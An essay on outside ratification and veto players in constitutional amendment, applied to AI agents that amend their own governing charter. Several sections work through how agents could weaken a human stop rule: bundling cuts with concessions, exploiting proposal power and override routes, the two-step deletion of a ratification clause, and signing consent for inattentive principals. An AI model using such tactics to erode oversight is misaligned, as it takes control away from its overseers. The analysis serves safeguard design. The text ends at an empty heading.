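# Outside ratification and veto players in amending a charter

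## Charters, amendment clauses and consent from outside

Under an outside ratification rule, an organisation's assembly can vote to change the constitution, but the change takes effect only if somebody outside the assembly also consents. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States all have such a rule. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is needed for a change. A veto player can protect a rule from the assembly, but it can also block a change that nearly everybody else wants.

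The idea has lately become relevant to AI because some researchers now put groups of AI agents (programs that run on language models and act on their own over many steps) under written constitutions that the agents may amend. In two such studies, the agents' vote was enough to change the constitution. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran simulated towns of ten agents each for fifteen days. Any agent at the town hall could draft a proposal, and proposals passed with 70 per cent approval. In the town where every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents added 32 articles to their constitution, including one on a tax on inaction. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, gave six agents a blank constitution and let them fill it in by simple majority, with a round of amendments every ten turns.

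Suppose that one article of such a constitution lets a named person stop any agent at any time. With all ten agents present, seven votes would delete that article. The designer does not know how the agents would vote, and considers adding a rule that no amendment takes effect until the humans the agents work for have approved it. Would that rule keep the stop article in place?

The two experiments show that agents will legislate when allowed to, but not whether they would repeal a stop rule. One result does give the designer some reason to worry. Niranjani and colleagues found that agents never proposed a rule to punish free-riders in thirty runs, and they attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to sanction its own members. The study used a single model, and failing to write a rule is different from repealing one. Still, such a group seems unlikely to write a rule that lets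 somebody stop an agent. Human institutions offer a longer record, since states have written outside consent into their founding documents since at least 1781.

### The terms

A charter is a body's highest set of written rules, which fix how it makes and changes all its other rules. National constitutions, founding treaties and the constitution of a simulated town are all charters. The amendment clause is the part of a charter that governs changes to the charter itself. In 1890 John Burgess, a founder of American political science, called it the most important part of a constitution. Tsebelis (2025) cites this judgement with approval in *Changing the Rules*, but notes that several later scholars think the clause matters very little.

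The voting body is the assembly whose members propose and vote on amendments. Ratification is a further act of consent that an amendment needs to take effect after it has won the vote. An outside ratifier is an actor, other than the voting body, whose ratification is required. It may be one person, one state, or a group that decides by its own vote.

An entrenched rule is harder to change than ordinary rules. Tsebelis distinguishes three levels of change. At the first, legislatures pass laws and courts interpret them within the limits the constitution sets. At the second, amendments alter those limits by a procedure the constitution lays down. At the third, a coup, a revolution or a general agreement to start again replaces the constitution by a procedure it does not contain. Entrenchment prevents ordinary lawmaking from changing a rule and can also make amendment harder, but it offers no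 protection once people abandon the charter.

An oversight clause, finally, is a charter rule that lets humans inspect, correct, stop or overrule agents. The designer's stop rule is one.

### Devices that resemble it

The most obvious way to entrench a clause is to require more votes to amend it. But a higher threshold stops an amendment only when members of the voting body disagree, and agents may not disagree much. In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. At most about eight proposals can have met any opposition, so a unanimity rule would have passed nearly everything that the 70 per cent threshold did. This may be an extreme case, since all ten agents ran on one model. In a town that mixed models from four companies, Akkil and colleagues found approval close to 55 per cent, the level below which they describe gridlock, so a high threshold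 would have stopped many proposals there. Outside ratification can stop an amendment even when the voting body is unanimous, because someone outside the body must also consent.

Requiring outside ratification differs from making a clause unamendable, because the voting body can still propose any change and someone else can agree to it. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment, whoever consented, to two provisions that limited Congress's power to restrict the slave trade and to levy certain taxes. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, places a similar limit on its agents, who can legislate on operations but cannot amend the procedural rules, which humans control. If the stop rule names a person who has since left the company, agents and an outside ratifier can correct it together, whereas an unamendable clause would keep that person's name permanently.

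A court can also block an amendment, but judges decide only whether the change is lawful. A ratifier can reject a change because it doesn't want it, doesn't have to give a reason, and can refuse by doing nothing. In Colombia, as Tsebelis recounts, the Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe serve a second consecutive term, then struck down a proposed referendum on a third. The judges found that the procedure was faulty and that the change was so large it amounted to replacing the constitution. Courts can also fail to protect a constitution's limits on amendment. The Honduran constitution made its presidential term limits expressly unamendable, but the country's Constitutional Court, under extreme pressure from the president, ruled the limits themselves unconstitutional.

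A veto over charter amendments can also be confused with a veto over ordinary decisions, especially at the United Nations, where the same five states hold both. Security Council decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine votes out of fifteen, including those of the five permanent members, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. The permanent members have a separate power to block a Charter amendment by withholding ratification.

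American practice requires the consent of different parties for ordinary laws and for constitutional amendments. The President can veto a bill but, as the Supreme Court has understood it since 1798, has no formal part in amending the Constitution. State legislatures have no vote on a federal statute, but an amendment normally needs ratification by three quarters of them. The distinction matters for AI agents because of speed. Akkil and colleagues object that continuous human oversight limits a system of agents to human speed. That objection is much weaker when a human approves only changes to the charter, not daily decisions.

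### Four kinds of outside ratifier

Charters differ in whose consent they require for an amendment, and some name particular powers. Article 108 of the United Nations Charter (Chapter XVIII) requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Other charters require every member's consent to an amendment. Under Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, ordinary treaty amendments enter into force only after all member states have ratified them. The first charter of the United States, the Articles of Confederation of 1781, had much the same rule for its thirteen states.

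A charter may also give a veto only to the party whose right is at stake. The standard example is the closing proviso of Article V of the US Constitution, which says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Each state has two senators whatever its population. An amendment that cut Delaware to one senator would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, ratification by thirty-eight of the fifty states, and Delaware's consent.

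*Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022), part of the official commentary printed by the US Government Publishing Office, traces the proviso to late in the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three quarters of the states "might be brought to do things fatal to particular States", such as abolishing them or taking away their equality in the Senate. He first proposed barring amendments that affected a state's "internal police" as well. When the Convention voted that down, Sherman moved to strike out the amendment article. Gouverneur Morris then offered the narrower proviso about the Senate, and the delegates accepted it without debate. In his notes, James Madison attributed this to the "circulating murmurs of the small States".

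The commentary lists Article V's proviso on each state's equal vote in the Senate under "unamendable subjects", next to the clause that expired in 1808. The label is a little misleading, because a state can consent to losing its equal vote. Some scholars regard the proviso as declaratory rather than binding, because sovereignty rests with the people of the United States and past actors cannot bind the people's will. GPO answers from the text that a state's own people may consent to the loss, but the rest of the country cannot consent for them. On the wording, at least, that seems right. Article V makes each state an outside ratifier with a veto over one subject, the loss of its own equal vote.

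The remaining kind is a superior authority, a body that ranks above the one whose charter is being amended. Until 1982, the British Parliament had this role for Canada. Canada's constitution was a British statute, the British North America Act of 1867, and only that Parliament could change its main parts. Britain gave up most of its power over the self-governing dominions in the Statute of Westminster of 1931, but section 7 kept this power in place at Canada's request. According to the Government of Canada's *Background Paper, Patriation of the British North America Act* (1980), Canadian delegates had asked for the restriction so that neither the federal parliament nor a provincial legislature could rewrite the constitution by ordinary statute. This use of an outsider to protect a charter from the country's own legislatures is close to what the designer of the agents' constitution has in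 mind.

In practice, both houses of the Canadian parliament would send a request to the Crown, the Canadian government would attach a draft bill, and Westminster would pass it. A speaker in the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Canada Bill* said there had been at least fourteen such Acts.

It was less clear whether London could refuse. According to the 1980 paper, the British Parliament had to enact a proper request and could not look behind it. But officials wrote it for a government that wanted London to comply, and others put the duty more weakly. In a written answer in Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament, the minister Roy Hattersley said only that compliance was "in accordance with precedent". By April 1981, as a question in Hansard (1981) records, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had concluded that a request for substantial change would not be "proper"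 unless a majority of the provinces supported it. That September, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that in strict law the British Parliament's power was intact and that it could act on whichever requests it chose.

Britain had a legal veto over Canadian amendments but nearly always treated it as a formality. In 1907, however, British Columbia objected to an amendment that all the other provinces had accepted, and by the Government of Canada's own account, the British government made a small change to accommodate it. The veto ended on 17 April 1982, when Canada's new constitution came into force and Britain lost its power to legislate for the country.

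### What makes a ratifier "outside"

Westminster was clearly outside Canada's legislatures, since it shared no members with them. The permanent members of the Security Council are harder to classify because they also sit in the General Assembly, which votes on Charter amendments, and vote there like any other member. They count as outside ratifiers because ratification is a second decision, which each state makes through its own constitutional process.

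The first amendments to the Charter show that a state can vote against an amendment and later ratify it. On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, as President Lyndon Johnson reported in a message printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). All five later ratified the amendments. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, the Soviet Union was the first of them to do so, in February 1965, and the United States was the last, on 31 August, the day the amendments entered into force.

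Between the vote and the ratifications, governments had more than a year to think. Johnson explained that the United States had abstained to keep "complete freedom of action" while officials studied the proposals. The Senate, which had cast no vote in New York, now had a say because Johnson could not ratify without its consent. Each state's weight also changed. France was one of 11 opponents in the Assembly and lost, but at the ratification stage it could have stopped the amendments alone by not ratifying them.

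A ratifier can therefore belong to the voting body and still act as an outside check, provided that winning the vote does not also secure the ratification. This condition is hard for AI agents to meet. Each agent acts for a human principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. Principals who read a proposed amendment and decide on it themselves are in roughly the same position as the Senate in 1965. But if a busy principal leaves the paperwork to the agent, the agent that voted to delete the stop rule will also sign the consent.

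## What a veto player does to the set of possible amendments

A human who signs whatever the agents have passed has a formal veto but no effect on the charter. A theory by George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, covers both this case and the case where the ratifier wants something different from the agents. It derives the set of amendments that could pass from the amendment rule and what each actor wants.

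### Winset, core and absorption

Suppose each veto player has an ideal position on some question and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Each then has a set of alternatives it prefers to the present rule. The winset is the overlap of all these sets. If they don't overlap, the present rule stays.

Adding a veto player can shrink the set of amendments that every player would accept or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The set shrinks if the new player rejects an amendment that all the others would accept. It cannot grow because requiring another player's consent doesn't make the existing players accept anything they would otherwise reject.

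Each winset is defined for one particular status quo. To find what an amendment rule protects in general, Tsebelis identifies all the positions whose winset is empty and calls them the core. Lawyers use the same word for clauses that a constitution forbids anyone to amend, as he notes in the chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*. Tsebelis's core depends on the actors' preferences as well as the rules, so an election can change it without any change to the constitution's text. Before 1994, Mexico's PRI party had a large enough majority to amend the constitution alone, so any provision it disliked lay outside the core.

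His standard illustration has seven legislators at positions 1 to 7 on a line, and five of the seven must approve an amendment. A provision at 3 cannot be amended, because legislators 3 to 7 would oppose a move to the left and legislators 1 to 3 would oppose a move to the right. The same reasoning applies to all positions from 3 to 5, which make up the core. A provision at 6 can be amended, because legislators 1 to 5 would vote to move it left. If the rule required six votes, the core would run from 2 to 6.

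Tsebelis then supposes that three of the seven legislators move further right than anyone had been before, while legislators 1 and 2 stay where they were. Even so, with five votes needed, a provision can move only from legislator 3's old position to their slightly different new one. With six votes needed, it can't move at all, because legislator 2 must agree and hasn't changed position. The result depends on the most reluctant actor whose consent is necessary and hardly at all on average opinion.

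If an outsider can also veto amendments by the same seven legislators, with five votes still needed, the effect depends on the outsider's position. An outsider at 6.5 would veto moving a provision left from 6, so the core expands to run from 3 to 6.5. An outsider at 4 adds nothing, because at least four legislators would vote against any amendment this outsider would veto, and three are enough to defeat it. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for such cases, where an added veto player blocks only what the existing ones would already block.

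Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, compared 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015. They note that an upper house with the same party make-up as the lower house is unlikely to constrain the formation of governments, whatever its formal powers. They also found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish the veto institutions that constrained governments most, unless the same parties consistently controlled both bodies. In Finland, one of their examples, a third of parliament could suspend a bill until after the next election until 1987. The Finnish constitution was fairly hard to amend, but this minority veto was removed because every actor needed for the reform had come to want it.

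Tsebelis (2021) argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that a small core allows amendment but doesn't guarantee it, and he uses the idea of the core to rank the amendment rules of ninety-four democracies. A provision that nobody wants to change will survive under even the loosest rules.

If all ten agents in a simulated town have the same ideal point, that point is the only one in the core, whatever the voting threshold. A human ratifier who shares that ideal point, or who lets an agent fill in the ratification form, is absorbed, meaning that the human's veto doesn't change which amendments can pass.

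### Ten agents and one ratifier

Suppose a scale measures how strict the oversight clause is, from 0, where no human can inspect or stop an agent, to 10, where agents need permission for every step. The current clause is at 8, and all the agents want about 3. Any cut that brings the clause closer to 3 would get every agent's vote.

One human, whose ideal level *h* is below 8, must now ratify any amendment. The human will accept a new level *x* if it is at least as close to *h* as the present level of 8 is, that is, if |*x* − *h*| ≤ 8 − *h*. This holds for every *x* from 2*h* − 8 to 8. The agents will propose the lowest level in this range, or 3 if the range includes it.

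| Ratifier's ideal level (*h*) | Levels the ratifier accepts | Result if the agents write the proposal | Result if the ratifier writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 3 to 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 only | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 to 10 | 8 | 8 |

A ratifier whose ideal is 7 wants a modest relaxation of the present rule, which is at 8. If the agents offer 6, the ratifier is indifferent, because 6 and 8 are equally far from 7, so an offer slightly above 6 would secure consent. The rule then moves about twice as far as the ratifier wanted and leaves the ratifier almost no better off. For every point by which the ratifier's ideal falls below the present level, the agents can lower the rule by two points, until it reaches the 3 they want. Even a ratifier at 5.5, who wants much stricter oversight than the agents do, would accept 3.

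The veto guarantees that an amendment won't leave the ratifier worse off, by the ratifier's own standards, than the present rule, but it doesn't hold the charter at the level the ratifier thinks best. If the ratifier's ideal is exactly 8, the veto is enough to keep the rule at 8. Otherwise some of the protection can be negotiated.

The ratifier at 5 shrinks the winset without changing the outcome. This person's veto removes every level below 2, but the agents never wanted to go below 2, so oversight falls to 3, just as it would with no ratifier. The veto would change the outcome only if the rule started at a lower level. If it started at 5, for example, this ratifier would refuse any cut.

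If the human's ideal stays at 7, the agents won't wear the human down with a series of small cuts. The core runs from 3 to 7, so a rule that has reached 6 stays there. Small steps would serve the agents badly, because a human who was offered 7 would accept it and then refuse every later proposal.

A ratifier whose views change is more of a problem, because the agents can lower the rule while the human is complacent, but the human can't raise it again when alarmed. Suppose the human gets used to level 6 and comes to think 5.5 would be fine. The agents can now get 5 ratified. If an incident instead alarms the human, who now wants to go back to 8, the agents refuse, since they prefer 6 to anything higher.

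The agents have this power because an amendment needs their votes as well as the human's consent. That is also why oversight doesn't change in the table's last row, where the human thinks it should be at 9 and blocks every cut, while the agents block every increase. A designer who finds a gap in the stop rule after launch would be in the same position, unless the charter lets humans tighten oversight alone.

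A mutual veto also discourages trials. A human might be willing to try level 6 for a month to see whether anything goes wrong, but has good reason to refuse if the agents can then block the return to 8. Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a related problem in which a committee chooses in each period between a risky reform and a safe alternative. The committee can achieve the best course of experimentation if it can shift even small amounts of money between members, but when some members have a veto, it must be able to shift a large enough amount.

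If several humans ratify together, their voting rule determines whose ideal point counts. Suppose seven principals have ideals of 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. If four must approve, the agents can lower the charter's rule to 5, since the four most lenient principals will all accept that. If five must approve, the agents can lower it to 6. If all seven must approve, the person at 8 blocks every cut. The same seven people can therefore give weak or complete protection, depending on how many of them must approve.

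### Who writes the proposal

When the ratifier's ideal is 7, the outcome is 6 if the agents write the proposal, and 7 if the human writes it and the agents can only accept or refuse. The agents accept 7 because it is closer to their ideal of 3 than the status quo of 8 is. Writing the proposal matters most when the ratifier's ideal is 5.5, where it shifts the outcome by two and a half points.

The model behind this comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), which analyses local budget referenda where one body writes the budget and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, which economists call the reversion point. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) begins with the importance of the reversion point. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more they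 will accept to avoid it, so a body that likes large budgets can ask for one well above what the voters would have chosen.

In the oversight example the fallback is the present rule, so a safety margin that the ratifier considers unnecessary leaves oversight weaker than no margin at all. Suppose the ratifier's ideal is 7, but the designer starts the charter at 10 for safety. The ratifier will then accept anything from 4 to 10, because nothing in that range is worse for it than the present rule, and the agents propose 4. If the charter had started at 8, they would have got 6. If it had started at 7, the ratifier would have rejected any change.

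All these figures assume that the agents make one offer and the human believes no better one will follow. A human who can refuse 6 and ask for 7 may well get 7, because the agents prefer it to another round at 8. How much the human can gain this way depends on which side is harmed more by delay. A human who badly needs some other part of the amendment is poorly placed to reject it.

The figures also assume that the agents know the human's ideal. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 7 or 7.5. A proposal of 7 would pass in either case, but a proposal of 6 would pass only if the ideal is 7. Compared with proposing 7, the agents gain one point if 6 passes and lose one if it fails and the rule stays at 8. The odds are even, so if the agents thought 7.5 slightly more likely, they would propose 7. A ratifier whose limits are hard to read therefore gets better offers. Agents that have handled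 a principal's correspondence for a year will probably have a good idea of those limits.

### Amendments that cover two subjects

The amendment discussed so far changes only one number, but real amendments often combine several changes. Combining changes weakens a ratifier's veto, even if the ratifier thinks the present oversight rule is perfect.

A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measures the share of the agents' time that goes to the principal's own projects. The charter sets time at 2 and oversight at 8. The principal wants time at 6 and oversight kept at 8, while the agents want time kept at 2 and oversight cut to 3. If both sides care equally about the two subjects and judge a package by its straight-line distance from what they want, the current charter is 4 units from the principal's ideal, and the principal will accept any package that is no further away. Within that limit, the best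 package for the agents sets time at 3.5 and oversight at about 4.9. The principal would therefore ratify a package that cuts oversight by more than three points, even though it would reject any cut to oversight proposed alone.

Tsebelis's analysis of two-dimensional cores helps to explain this. When members disagree on two subjects at once, an assembly that decides by simple majority often has no core, meaning that for any package there is another that a majority prefers. If one person has a veto, the core always contains at least that person's ideal package, because they will refuse to leave it. But the veto protects that package only as a whole. Once the charter departs from the ratifier's wishes on any subject, the agents can offer concessions on that subject in exchange for changes to others.

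When two bodies must both approve an amendment, the core includes the positions between theirs. An amendment that needs two thirds of both chambers of a congress is hard to pass if the chambers want different things, because moving the charter towards one chamber's position moves it away from the other's. Mexico also requires a majority of the states, which enlarges the core further if the states' preferences differ from the chambers'.

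### A way round the ratifier

Tsebelis's second rule is the reverse of the one about added consent. Adding an alternative route to amendment can shrink the core or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, because a provision is safe only if no route in the charter can change it.

When Tsebelis analysed Chile's constitution in *Veto Players and Constitutional Change* (2018), most amendments needed three fifths of both chambers and the president's consent. Requiring the president's consent enlarged the core, because the president could refuse what the chambers agreed on. But two thirds of both chambers could override the president, which made the core smaller again. The president could then call a plebiscite and, by winning it, defeat Congress. Tsebelis concluded that a president prepared to use the plebiscite could change anything with the voters' support, provided that Congress overrode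 the president instead of letting the amendment drop.

An override can undo the effect of a human's veto when the agents all want the same thing. Suppose nine agents out of ten can override a human who refuses to ratify. If all ten want 3, they will reach nine votes every time, and the core will return to the single point it was before the human had a veto. Overrides of this sort are common in human constitutions and seem reasonable, because they prevent one absent or obstinate person from blocking every amendment.

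### Veto power in the laboratory

The calculations above assume that people reject every amendment that leaves them worse off and accept all others. Economists have tested vetoes on real people, mostly in games where a small committee divides a sum of money.

Some of this work draws on Eyal Winter's *Voting And Vetoing* (1994), which showed that members without a veto earn nothing in the equilibrium of a bargaining game. Roughly, this is because the veto player can choose which of the others to deal with, but none of them can reach an agreement without the veto player. Winter also studied reducing this power by setting a deadline for negotiations or adding members without a veto.

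*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested the theory in the laboratory. Sung's doctoral thesis, summarised in *Dissertation abstract* (2007), describes the design. Some committees had a veto player and others did not, and each time a proposal failed, the money available shrank by 5 per cent in some committees and by 50 per cent in others. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree, a result that Winter's theory does not address. In these committees, proposals by veto players won less consensus than proposals by other members, and members without a veto were more willing to compromise than veto players. Members of committees with no veto player were in between.

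Sung judged that veto players became excessively powerful when they also had the right to propose. The thesis recommends limiting that right, for example by restricting veto players' chances to chair the committee.

In these games the committee divides the money once. A charter is different, because an amendment stays in force and becomes the starting point for the next one. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari 2021) builds this into the game. It placed 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in committees of three, each with one veto player. In every round, a committee divided 60 tokens, worth two dollars. All three members entered proposals, and the computer picked one at random. It passed if the veto player and at least one other member voted for it. If it failed, the committee kept the division from the previous round. After each round, a die roll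 decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was one half in some sessions and three quarters in others, and the higher chance gave subjects more reason to think ahead.

The veto players' share rose gradually from round to round. Divisions that gave the veto player at least 40 of the 60 tokens made up 36 per cent of outcomes in the more patient committees and 43 per cent in the less patient ones. Committees that reached such a division moved away from it only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Nunnari's explanation is that a veto player who proposes can take tokens from the richer of the other two members and give some of them to the poorer one in return for a vote, which leaves the poorer member better off now but with less bargaining power later.

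By the counts in Nunnari's tables, the patient committees voted down 375 of 844 proposals (44 per cent) and the impatient ones 293 of 824 (36 per cent). Rejection carried no direct penalty, since the old division continued. The subjects also kept fair divisions much longer than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, a division that gives all three members a substantial share should disappear at once, but in the laboratory it survived from one round to the next 80 per cent of the time in patient committees and 55 per cent in impatient ones.

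In another model, from *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, members without a veto can protect each other when they are patient and start with large shares, which limits the veto player's gains.

Nunnari's most relevant result for outside ratification is a theorem about a veto player who can never propose. In the class of equilibria he considers, that player's share stays at its initial level forever, because the others won't offer more and the veto player won't accept less. The ratifier at 7 in the oversight example likewise ended exactly as well off as at the start. A human who can only approve or refuse amendments holds a defensive power. The fear that a veto will let its holder take over the charter applies mainly to holders who can also write amendments.

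The subjects were students dividing small sums, where one member's gain is always another's loss. Human principals and their agents presumably share some interests, so the token counts don't transfer to them. The pattern of behaviour, in which people with a veto hold out for more and agreement takes longer, seems more likely to transfer.

### Unanimity, or a majority with a veto

In all these games the players know which amendments they want, but ratifiers often don't. Seven principals considering a technical amendment may all want a charter that keeps the agents under control, but not know whether the amendment would help. Each may have noticed something different, so their vote has to combine what they know as well as give each of them the power to stop a mistake.

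The obvious way to give every member a veto is to require unanimity. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compares unanimity with majority rule with a veto. Under unanimity, a member can consent or block. Under majority rule with a veto, a member can vote for, vote against, or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority of the votes are in favour and nobody vetoes. Every member can stop the proposal under either rule, but under unanimity a member with mild doubts can't express them in the vote without blocking the proposal. Diplomats argued about this in the early years of the UN Security Council, where at first a permanent member could not dissent without vetoing.

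In the experiment, a computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability. In the main version, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Each of nine group members privately saw one ball and then voted, without talking to the others. Everyone earned 100 points if the group chose the right jar and 10 if it didn't. Red stood for the status quo and blue for the reform.

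If each member under unanimity consented after seeing a blue ball and blocked after seeing a red one, the group would adopt a good reform only about 4 per cent of the time, because all nine members would have to see blue. But a member who sees red has reason to consent anyway. Her vote matters only if the other eight all consent. If they are reporting honestly, they have all seen blue, and eight blue balls against her one red put the odds at more than 370 to 1 in favour of the blue jar. Yet if everybody ignored red balls, the vote would contain no information. In equilibrium, members who see red consent about 77 per cent of the time, and the group makes the wrong decision in about a third of cases.

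The third option removes the difficulty. Members vote for the colour they saw, nobody vetoes, and the majority decides. With nine votes of this quality, the majority should be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

Bouton and colleagues ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn in 2012, each with 18 subjects and 50 rounds. In the second half of the rounds, groups made mistakes 12.7 per cent of the time under majority rule with a veto and 38.3 per cent of the time under unanimity. Nearly all the difference came from good reforms that the unanimity groups turned down. Under unanimity, 31 per cent of subjects always blocked when they saw a red ball, while 41 per cent never did, and the second group couldn't make up for the first. Under majority rule with a veto, subjects who saw a red ball used their veto only 2.3 per cent of the time.

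Plain majority rule did just as well as majority rule with a veto in that version, with 12.3 per cent mistakes, but the veto helped with a different set of jars. In this set, 99 per cent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, and only 30 per cent of the balls in the red jar were red. A red ball is therefore thirty times as likely to come from the red jar, while eight blue balls are only about sixteen times as likely to come from the blue jar, so one member who sees red should outweigh eight who see blue. Plain majority rule produced mistakes 29.3 per cent of the time with these jars, compared with 13.3 per cent for majority rule with a veto and 10.0 per cent for unanimity. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

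For a group of human ratifiers, the choice therefore depends on how strong one person's objection is as evidence. Most amendments to a charter are probably like the first pair of jars, where any single reader's doubt is weak evidence, and principals should be able to vote no without blocking the amendment. An amendment to the stop rule may be more like the second pair. If six principals see nothing wrong and the seventh has found the sentence that disables the stop button, the amendment should fail. Majority rule with a veto handles both kinds reasonably well, so a designer doesn't need to sort amendments in advance.

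This advantage depends on common aims. If the seven principals know what they want and disagree about it, as with ideals running from 5 to 8, anyone who dislikes a cut will veto it, and the rule works just like unanimity. The experiment also didn't let subjects talk before voting, and earlier experiments by Goeree and Yariv, which Bouton and colleagues cite, found that voting rules matter much less when people can. Each subject in Bonn drew a separate ball. If seven principals all rely on one summary of the amendment, written by one of the agents, they have in effect all seen the same ball, and no voting rule can get more information from their votes than that ball provides.

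## Protecting the ratification clause itself

A clause that requires outside consent is part of the charter, so the voting body may be able to amend it like any other article. If so, the agents can remove the human's veto first and then change the rule it protected.

### The two-step amendment

Suppose the charter of a ten-agent town has three articles:

1. A named human may stop any agent at any time.
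2. An amendment to Article 1 takes effect only after the human principals ratify it.
3. Seven of the ten agents may amend any article, subject to Article 2.

If the agents vote to delete Article 1, the principals can refuse to ratify, so the agents first vote to delete Article 2. This needs no ratification because it leaves Article 1 unchanged, and it takes effect at once. The agents then delete Article 1 in a second vote, when no rule requires anybody else's consent. They need two votes because a single amendment deleting both articles would amend Article 1, and the principals could block it.

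On the oversight scale used earlier, the rule would fall from 8 to 3, the agents' ideal, even if a human wanted to keep it at 8.

The repair is to extend Article 2 to cover itself: "An amendment to Article 1 or to this article takes effect only after the human principals ratify it." The philosopher Peter Suber calls this self-entrenchment and, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, gives the model wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." His example forbids amendment altogether, whereas the repaired Article 2 allows it if the human principals ratify it.

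The agents can no longer delete Article 2 on their own, but they can still amend Article 3 so that seven votes are enough "whatever Article 2 provides". They can also leave all three articles unchanged and add a fourth, under which nobody may stop an agent in the middle of a task. That would protect a busy agent nearly all the time. The ratification clause therefore also has to cover the amendment clause and any new rule that changes the effect of the protected articles.

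Requiring ratification for every amendment is simpler. Article 108 of the UN Charter does this. It applies to "Amendments to the present Charter", with no exceptions, so a General Assembly that wanted to end the five permanent members' veto over amendments would need all five to ratify the change. Article 109 sets the same requirement for alterations proposed by a special conference, so a conference cannot avoid the veto. For agents, the drawback of such a broad rule is that their principals have more to read. In the Claude town, principals would have had to read every article the agents added, though few of those articles can have had much to do with oversight.

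Article V of the US Constitution is more exposed, at least on its wording. Its proviso protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but doesn't mention the proviso itself. Read literally, Article V would let thirty-eight states repeal the proviso, since the repeal alone wouldn't reduce any state's vote, and then ratify a second amendment cutting Delaware to one senator. No court has had to decide the question, but one might well treat the two amendments as one, or hold that Delaware had already lost a protection at the first step.

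### Third-party consent in nonprofit law

American nonprofit corporations can name an outside ratifier in their founding documents, and state law addresses the two-step amendment directly. The rule comes from a section on "approval by third persons" in the Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act of 1987, a template the American Bar Association drafted for states to adopt.

The Iowa Legislature's statute *Approval by third persons* (2004) lets a corporation's articles require written approval from a named person or group other than the board for any change to the articles or bylaws. The corporation can amend that requirement only with written approval from the same person or group. A religious order that founded a school, for example, could hand over the board to others and keep a veto over the school's purpose.

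The second sentence is the same fix as in the sample charter, but it is in Iowa's statutes rather than the school's articles. Only the state legislature can repeal it, so a board that wants to be free of the order can't begin by doing so.

States have adopted the section with small differences, some of which affect what it protects. The Vermont General Assembly's *Approval by third persons* matches Iowa's in substance and protects a consent requirement only if it is in the articles. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Approval by third persons* (1993) also protects a consent requirement in the bylaws, the more detailed rules that boards can usually change more easily.

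Arizona made the protection optional. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Approval by third persons*, the third person must approve changes to the approval requirement "unless the articles of incorporation or bylaws otherwise provide". Suppose the order's veto covers amendments to the school's articles but not to its bylaws. The board could perhaps add a first step to the two-step amendment by adopting a bylaw that removes the protection. It could then delete the veto from the articles and change the school's purpose. A careful lawyer for the order would insist from the start that the veto cover the bylaws too.

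These statutes also carry a risk for the corporation. If the order dissolves, nobody can give the written approval, and on the plain wording the school can't remove the requirement either. A judge would probably find a solution, but the drafter can avoid the problem by naming an office or a successor as well as a particular person or body.

### Veto shares in steward-owned companies

Some businesses protect their rules with a share rather than the kind of clause the nonprofit statutes use. In a steward-owned company, the people who run the business hold the votes but can't take the profits for themselves or sell control for their own gain. The owners could remove these restrictions by amending the company's articles, so they give an outsider a share with a veto over such amendments.

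The Purpose Foundation holds veto shares, also known as golden shares, in companies around the world. In the usual split it describes, the stewards have 99 per cent of the control rights and no economic rights, while an independent non-profit holds the veto share, which carries the remaining 1 per cent. A right attached to the share, rather than its 1 per cent of the votes, lets the non-profit refuse changes to the articles that affect the steward-ownership principles. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* lists the Finnish company Sharetribe and the German search engine Ecosia among the users of this model, and describes the veto as covering an attempted sale of the company or changes to its structure.

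If the veto covers changes to the company's structure, it also protects the veto share, because abolishing the share would change the structure. If the veto covered only the wording of the purpose clause, the stewards could abolish the share first and then rewrite the purpose.

Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, examines an American version in which managers have all the votes, investors have all the economic rights, and an independent foundation has the veto. He presents it as an answer to a lack of trust, because neither managers nor investors have any legal assurance that the other will pursue both profit and purpose. If the managers could vote the veto away, it would give the investors no such assurance.

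### A trust that stockholders could override

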